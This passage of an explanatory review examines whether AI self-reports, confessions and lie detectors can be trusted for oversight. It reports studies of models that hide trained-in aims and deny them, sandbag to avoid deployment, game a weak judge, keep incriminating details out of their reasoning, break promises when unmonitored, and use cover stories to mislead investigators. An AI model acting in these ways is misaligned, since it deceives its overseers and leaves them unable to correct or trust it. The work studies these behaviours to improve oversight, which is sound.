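A model may not need much ability to inspect itself to locate an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected directions into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed, so chance was 11.1%. They also trained a probe to find the sentence from the model's activations just before its answer.

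| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released model, before assistant training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model already contained the information in a simple form but couldn't report it. Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe reached 37.2%. Because of how these models work, an injection leaves a trace that spreads to later tokens, so the model only has to learn to read an obvious signal. Its success is weak evidence about whether it could report something less accessible, such as why it chose an answer.

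The released model's accuracy also depended on the layer where the injection was made, falling from 89.6% at the first layer to 37.7% at layer 6. A poor score at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model is generally unable to do the task.

These results make it harder to generalise from Zou and colleagues' findings on random directions. Half of Rubin and colleagues' trials used random directions, so the model must have located the disturbance in at least 79% of those trials to average 89.6% overall. But Rubin and colleagues disturbed whole sentences rather than single words and gave the model no option to answer "none", which may explain the difference.

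### Reporting states that occur naturally

An injected thought isn't part of a model's normal operation. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) proposes studying models' reports of states that occur normally. In people, proprioception is the sense of where the body is. You can feel where your arm is with your eyes closed, and someone else can check whether you're right.

At some layers, many current models send each token to only a few of the small networks they contain, called experts. Geiping asks a model, for instance, which expert ranked highest at layer 17 for the word "cat" in its previous reply. One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. Other questions are about the probability the model gave to the next token, or how evenly it spread probability over the alternatives.

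A report counts as proprioception only if the state it describes exists whether or not the model reports it, and is not visible in the text. The report must also change when the state changes, even if the text stays the same. The first condition avoids the problem with mood ratings, where asking the question changed the state researchers wanted to measure.

Geiping found that models can learn to give several kinds of these self-reports without losing other abilities. The training uses the model's current states as the correct answers. If the answers were recorded before training changed the model, it would have to guess them from the text instead of using its current state.

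Here too, a model could be guessing from the text. If "cat" nearly always goes to the same expert, the model could memorise that without any access to the routing. A good test would be to send "cat" to a different expert without changing the text, and see whether the model reports the new expert.

These are also trained abilities, so they don't show that an ordinary model can report such states. Geiping points out that Perez and Long proposed training mostly on questions about proprioception, but ultimately cared about questions of introspection. Accurate reports about experts may be weak evidence that reports of moods or motives are accurate.

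### What the action-tendency account can explain

The action-tendency account explains quite well how models name injected concepts. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread", and this tendency alone may lead it to write that the thought is about bread. This would explain why correct names come late and become less common when the injection stops before the reply.

On Lindsey's reading, when the model disowns a word in its reply, it has compared that word with what it had been about to say. The descriptive account fits these cases equally well if it covers past tendencies as well as future ones, because the question was about what the model had been about to say.

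Detection is harder for the action-tendency account to explain. A direction for "bread" has no obvious connection to the claim that someone has altered the model's activations, and at the best settings a general bias towards "yes" explains only part of the effect. The explanation that the injection creates a tendency to answer "yes" to this particular question would fit any result, because every answer comes from a tendency to give it.

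The generic account can't explain why a model answers differently when the text is the same. It does explain parts of the model's reports other than the detection, such as the habit of denying unusual internal states and perhaps the vivid descriptions of how an injected thought felt.

These results all come from large, artificial disturbances. Zou and colleagues' injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they altered. Lindsey suggests that models may detect injections by picking out activations that don't fit the context. If so, the same mechanism may not help them detect ordinary states, which usually do fit. For example, uncertainty is a normal state for a model asked about an obscure date. A harmful tendency produced by training would be present in every conversation, so the mechanism might never pick it out as unusual.

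Detecting injections is weak evidence that a model can report its ordinary confidence, preferences or motives. Steering can change a model's stated confidence, which shows that the stated confidence depends on the altered state, but not that the model notices the change.

The disowned-words result is more likely to carry over to ordinary use, because models disown prefilled words even without an injection and without being told that researchers might alter their activations. Lindsey used the injection only to find out what this behaviour depends on. But the test covered a single word and a question asked immediately afterwards, which is very different from asking an agent whether it meant to delete a file an hour ago.

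## Deciding what self-reports can support in oversight

An overseer might use a self-report to decide whether to release an answer, skip a test, open an investigation or let an agent continue. A report can be good enough for one of these decisions and useless for another, so the overseer has to test it for the specific decision it will inform.

### Releasing or withholding answers on stated confidence

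The library's software releases an answer if the model's stated confidence is at least 90%. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and the software withholds 15% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Withheld | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| Released | 510 | 300 | 810 | 63% |

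The gate raises accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and almost half of the 190 answers it withholds are right. Even if all 190 were wrong, accuracy would rise only to 74%, because 210 of the model's 400 mistakes would remain.

These rates are realistic because the 10-point difference between them is within the range found in Kumaran's experiment, where the models without reasoning withheld wrong answers 2.8 to 22.4 percentage points more often than right ones.

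Whether the gate is useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and what happens to the withheld answers. Suppose nobody looks at them, and each answer a reader receives counts as 1 if it is right and −*c* if it is wrong. The gate then changes the total value by 100*c* − 90, so it beats releasing everything if *c* is above 0.9. The released answers are worth 510 − 300*c*, which is negative if *c* is above 1.7, and the library would then do better to switch the service off. The gate is therefore the best choice only if *c* is between 0.9 and 1.7.

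If a librarian checks the answers the gate withholds and always corrects the wrong ones, the librarian catches one mistake for every 1.9 checks. Checking the released answers too would catch one for every 2.7. So if preventing a mistake is worth ten checks, the librarian should check everything, and the gate doesn't reduce the number of checks.

The gate is more useful when the librarian has time for only 190 checks. Checking 190 answers at random would catch about 76 mistakes, and choosing them by confidence catches 24 more. A weak signal can help the librarian decide which answers to check first, even if it is too weak to show which ones readers can safely see unchecked.

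To find out how well its gate works, the library has to grade a sample of its own model's answers to its readers' questions. With 1,000 graded answers, it could estimate the 10-point difference to within about 5 points. With 100, the margin would be about 16 points, so the library couldn't rule out that the gate works no better than withholding answers at random. The library should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

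A confidence gate may fail by releasing nearly every answer, because the model rates them all at 95% or more, or by releasing plausible mistakes, such as 1903 for the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize. A model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is true, so a library whose model answers without reasoning should base the gate on log-probability confidence if it can. The library could also look up answers that are dates or names.

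### Asking what a model would do in untested situations

Suppose the library wants its model to handle overdue fines, and asks it how often it would break the rules by waiving a fine for an angry reader. The model's answer is "never". Before relying on such forecasts, the library should collect them for situations it has already tested, and check that they predict this model's behaviour better than its answers about AI agents in general do. Most forecasts fail this test, and they also tend to describe the model as behaving better than it does.

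Other models' records often predict a model's behaviour better than its own self-reports do. Across Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations, other models' measured behaviour had an average correlation of +0.53 with a model's own behaviour, compared with +0.04 for its direct self-reports. The correlation with other models' behaviour was +0.89 for picking wrong answers that earn more points, but −0.09 for breaking an airline's booking rules, where models differed most from one another. Waiving fines is closer to the airline test, so the library shouldn't rely on another model's record for that.

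If the library has to question the model, it will probably learn more by asking for a comparison between two situations than by asking for a rate. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, the average correlation rose to +0.22. For using a forbidden tool under pressure, it rose from 0.00 to +0.21, perhaps because a model can make the comparison without reporting any particular rate of misconduct. The comparisons may still reflect general knowledge of AI assistants, but they could help the library choose which situations to test first.

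Testing the model on invented scenarios isn't necessarily better than asking it what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from a description of each situation and measured what the models did in them. The results correlated at only +0.14 with behaviour in the real evaluations, although the correlation was +0.56 for blackmail, leaks and letting someone die. A supervised trial on real fines, with a librarian approving each decision, would avoid having to match an invented test to the real job.

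### What an admission and a denial are worth

An overseer can also ask a model whether it has broken its instructions or is pursuing a hidden aim. To interpret the answer, the overseer needs to know how often the model admits real misbehaviour and how often it confesses to misbehaviour that never happened. The overseer can measure both rates only on runs where the truth is already known.

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 runs. When asked, it admits to 20 of these and falsely admits to misbehaving in 10 of the other 950. Of the 30 admissions, 20 are true, so an admission raises the chance that the agent misbehaved in that run from 5% to 67%. A denial only lowers it to about 3%, because 30 of the 970 denials are false.

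A model's confession of misbehaviour is stronger evidence than a denial, because a well-behaved model has little reason to confess, while both a well-behaved model and one concealing its misbehaviour would deny it. A model may also sincerely deny an aim it has. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) discusses models that learned a hidden habit from transcripts of it. These models rarely described the habit when asked, even before anyone had trained them to conceal it.

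A model's admission can be weaker evidence when the model was pressed for it. As a control, Prasanna and colleagues directly asked a model with no planted habit about its goals and scored whether its answers matched each of 14 habit descriptions. False admissions stayed at or below 1.5% for 12 habits but reached 16.5% for the other two. When pressed to name a goal, the model often made one up, such as maximising user engagement or promoting its developer.

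If pressing the agent in the example made it admit to misbehaviour in 33 of the 50 real cases but also in 157 of the 950 clean ones, only 17% of its admissions would be true. The overseer would catch more misbehaviour but have to investigate 190 admissions instead of 30.

Lie detectors may not reliably verify a model's denials. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, tested detectors on 13 trained models that mentioned a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. The researchers scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so chance is 0.5. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models.

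A judge model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose hidden beliefs appeared in that reasoning. The score is little evidence of how well a judge would do on models whose hidden beliefs don't appear there.

### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI has tried to make admissions more reliable by rewarding them separately. After a model completes a task, a system message asks it for a confession. The confession lists the objectives a good answer should have met, evidence of whether the answer met each one, and any uncertainties and judgement calls. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI used this step in 25% of GPT-5's training on the tasks.

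A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating.

They argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so training favours the trick. When the model is then asked to confess, a false denial might also convince the judge 50% of the time. An honest confession will earn more reward on average if the judge accepts true admissions backed by evidence more often than that, so the judge doesn't have to be perfect.

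Barak and colleagues tested a model with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of set lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge got worse at noticing broken rules. The same judge also rewarded the model's confessions, but their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Once the model confesses that a sentence has the wrong length, even a judge that counts poorly can probably confirm it. Many other faults, such as a bad motive, are harder to confirm.

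*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in 11 of a wider set of 12 evaluations, the trained model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved. A confession rate of one half would help find problems but would leave many unreported.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After training, when the model had misbehaved, it more often said this had made it fail a specific objective and less often said it was unsure. Confessions about runs without misbehavior changed little. The model could have become more honest, or only more thorough. To tell which, OpenAI would need tests in which the model, before this training, lies in its confessions.

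The confessions seemed to get worse in tests of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The model had learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, most of the confessions that counted as failures were borderline. In these, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. An overseer who read these confessions would know about the wrong answers but might attribute them to lack of ability.

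Confessions also fail when a model is confused, since it can't confess a mistake it hasn't noticed. Because each confession follows a fixed list of objectives, it may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues therefore recommend using confessions alongside written reasoning. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, but in some cases the confession helped. Confessions also work when a model writes no reasoning.

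### Training a model to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that training a model on small admissions can lead to much larger ones. They wrote 385 school-level questions and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. In one, the model answered correctly and confirmed the answer when asked whether it was true. In the other, it answered incorrectly and admitted that the answer was false.

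They then gave the model long tasks, with instructions to pursue a hidden aim and keep it secret. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, however expensive. In another, it had to plan a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

They scored the answers with the F1 score, which combines recall *R*, the share of hidden aims the model admitted, and precision *P*, the share of its admissions that were true:

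F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted a hidden aim, so it scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted a hidden aim in at most 1% of runs that had none. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the aim's details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. Giving the model an innocent cover story to tell made no difference in three of the four tasks.

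This tests whether a model will disclose something, not whether it can find something out about itself. The hidden aim was written in its instructions, where anyone with access could have read it. The fine-tuned model reported the aim whether or not it had managed to carry it out. Li and colleagues warn that results may differ for aims a model acquires in training, because the model may not be able to put them into words.

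Because the secrecy order was an instruction, a model that had become worse at following instructions might disclose more without being more honest. The fine-tuned model followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61% of the time, compared with 72% before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but wasn't the main cause. The fine-tuned model also pursued its hidden aims as successfully as before, so the training helped only with discovering this afterwards.

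A company could avoid changing its deployed model by fine-tuning a separate copy and asking that copy about the deployed model's transcripts. In tests, the copy was slightly worse at detecting hidden aims, recovered fewer details, and was no longer resistant to cover stories.

### Getting models to describe trained-in behaviour

Later work deals with behaviour that comes from training and so can't be found by reading a prompt. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter that made each version describe its own behaviour, and attached the adapter to new models.

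An AI investigator examined 56 models with hidden behaviours that their makers had trained them to deny. It had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success. It identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

The adapter has trouble getting models to report broad aims accurately. One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploited errors in a scoring system. With the adapter, it admitted 16 of 52 habits, up from 2 without it, but it never said it was trying to maximise its score. In another test, 33.0% of replies from two models that secretly underperformed claimed something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of replies from similar models that weren't sandbagging. A single such claim is therefore fairly weak evidence of sandbagging.

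Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a new adapter for each model they audit. They record the model's activations on its fine-tuning data, just before it replies, and subtract its average activations on ordinary prompts. This gives a direction for whatever the model learned. They then train the adapter on general questions about how the model behaves, minimising

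total loss = text loss + behaviour loss + 10 × description loss.

The text loss keeps the replies in ordinary English. The behaviour loss pushes the activations towards the learned direction, so that the behaviour is active inside the model while it answers. A model can respond to that push by performing the behaviour instead of describing it, so the description loss penalises activations that drift too far towards performing. The researchers identified what performing looks like in the activations from pairs of replies that either mentioned a style or used it.

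They examined this problem in a model that switches to French when its input contains a particular token. The table shows the results, out of 500 replies each time, of changing one part of the method.

| Version of the method | Described the behaviour in English | Replied in French |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 16.6% | 7 replies |
| Without the text loss | 0% | 498 replies |
| Without the behaviour loss | 4.8% | 1 reply |
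| Without the description loss | 5.2% | 0 replies |
| Random direction in place of the learned one | 0% | 0 replies |

Without the description loss, the adapter almost always made the model speak French when asked about itself. With a stronger push towards the learned direction, adding that loss cut the French replies from 12 to 1 and raised correct descriptions from 1.4% to 30.6%. The internal state behind a behaviour can therefore produce either the behaviour or a report of it, and getting the report takes extra training.

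Across seven hidden behaviours and a control model with none, Kutsyk and Zieliński's method had an average hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for Shenoy and colleagues' adapter. The hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one of five replies described the target behaviour, so most replies can be wrong even when the rate is high. The share of all replies that described an invented behaviour fell from 59% to 29%. Independent raters found a smaller improvement, a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Even replies that described the right behaviour often included an invented trigger, such as a user writing a greeting in Spanish.

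The reports seem to depend on what the model has learned. When Kutsyk and Zieliński repeated the method at different stages of the French training, the hit rate was at most 0.08 before the model had properly learned the behaviour and above 0.50 afterwards. But they also trained the adapter on replies with affirmative openings, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual". The adapter is therefore better suited to suggesting what a model has learned than to deciding whether it has a hidden behaviour at all.

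Prasanna and colleagues get admissions another way, by training a second model to imitate a secretive model's ordinary chat replies. When asked directly about hidden behaviour, the secretive models admitted it 22% of the time on average, while their imitators reached 65% at their best point in training. The researchers think the imitators learn the behaviour faster than they learn to conceal it. Imitators built from a smaller model with different initial training admitted it much less often, so the method works best when the two models share an origin.

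### Training the words without the accuracy

Any of these methods could teach a model to sound frank without making its reports more accurate. In further experiments, Li and colleagues showed how easily this happens. When they trained GPT-4.1 only to admit wrong answers that they had written for it, it revealed no details of its hidden aims in any task. The training sentences were the same as before, but this time the model did not learn to produce the mistakes itself.

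Another test used hard questions to which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer. Training the model to say that this answer was false, which was correct but contrary to what it seemed to believe, produced almost no disclosure of hidden aims. Training it to say that the answer was true restored much of the effect. The disclosures depended more on whether the admissions matched the model's beliefs than on whether they were correct.

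A reward can also encourage false claims directly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards for checkable answers lead a model to bluff, and proposes a way to check a reward for this problem before training. Its experiments cover small models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, so the method might not work for confessions about long agent runs.

To find out whether training has improved more than the wording of a model's self-reports, an overseer can test the model on kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in the training, including cases where the judge couldn't have seen the evidence. The test also needs to include plenty of runs in which the model didn't misbehave, so that the overseer can measure false admissions. If true and false admissions rise together, the model may only have learned to confess more.

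### Monitoring an agent's declared next step

An agent often does what it has just said it will do next, because the statement is still in the conversation. But agents sometimes agree to a procedure and then take a shortcut. Tests should therefore include long tasks where shortcuts are available, and compare what the agent said it would do with its logged actions, not with its final summary.

Agents may also keep promises because they expect a reward for it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes experiments on models from different stages of training in the line that includes OpenAI's o3. The models were given different beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. A model from late in training broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded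 finishing the task. A model from early in training showed only a small difference. An agent that keeps its promises in tests may therefore break them more often if it comes to believe that nobody is grading its honesty.

A declaration is safer when software enforces it. If the library's agent declares that it will renew three loans, the software can show a librarian the exact commands, then run only those and block anything else the agent attempts. The librarian doesn't have to trust the agent to do what it declared, but still has to judge whether the commands are harmless.

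### How developers use self-reports now

In recent system cards, the main evidence about misalignment comes from what models do. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's actions and written reasoning whenever the model uses tools. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

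However, OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Confessions are one candidate, but a model that can keep incriminating details out of its reasoning may also be able to keep them out of a confession.

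Anthropic uses self-ratings in its welfare assessments. For misalignment, its system card for Claude Mythos Preview documents cases in which the model covered up its own wrongdoing, such as working around missing permissions. Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it recognised a test without saying so. In its later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low". It said that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are behavioural evidence, had increased its uncertainty. Its August 2026 risk report also discusses this reason.

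### Using self-reports as leads

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors, and the distinction applies equally to self-reports. The weak hope is that lie detectors will be one tool among many that help investigators find problems. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as 95% confidence that a model doesn't have a particular aim. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible but the strong one well out of reach for current methods.

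The case for using reports as leads is that asking for them takes almost no effort. In the example with 50 bad runs in 1,000, investigating the agent's 30 admissions would uncover 20 bad runs, while investigating 30 runs at random would uncover one or two. Prasanna and colleagues found a similar benefit when an AI auditor read three random answers from each model. The auditor identified at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of attempts with the more talkative imitators, compared with 38% with the original models.

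One objection is that false leads take up investigators' time, particularly when an adapter confidently describes behaviour the model doesn't have. A model could also mislead investigators. Li and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a hidden aim and a harmless cover story, then started its reply for it with words such as "My secret objective is". The model mentioned the cover story in at least 97% of the interrogations, and in three of the four tasks the investigators recovered far fewer details of the real aim.

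A more serious objection is that people may check less carefully after a denial. If staff in the example stopped checking the runs where the agent denied misbehaving, they would miss 30 of the 50 bad ones. An overseer can avoid this by adding a check when the agent admits misbehaving, and never dropping one because it denies it.

A false lead wastes little time when the overseer can check it quickly. If the library's agent says it told a reader that a book was on loan without looking it up, staff can check this in the catalogue's search log in a minute. If it says that it may care too much about pleasing readers, staff could spend weeks testing for that, and should probably wait until its behaviour also suggests it.
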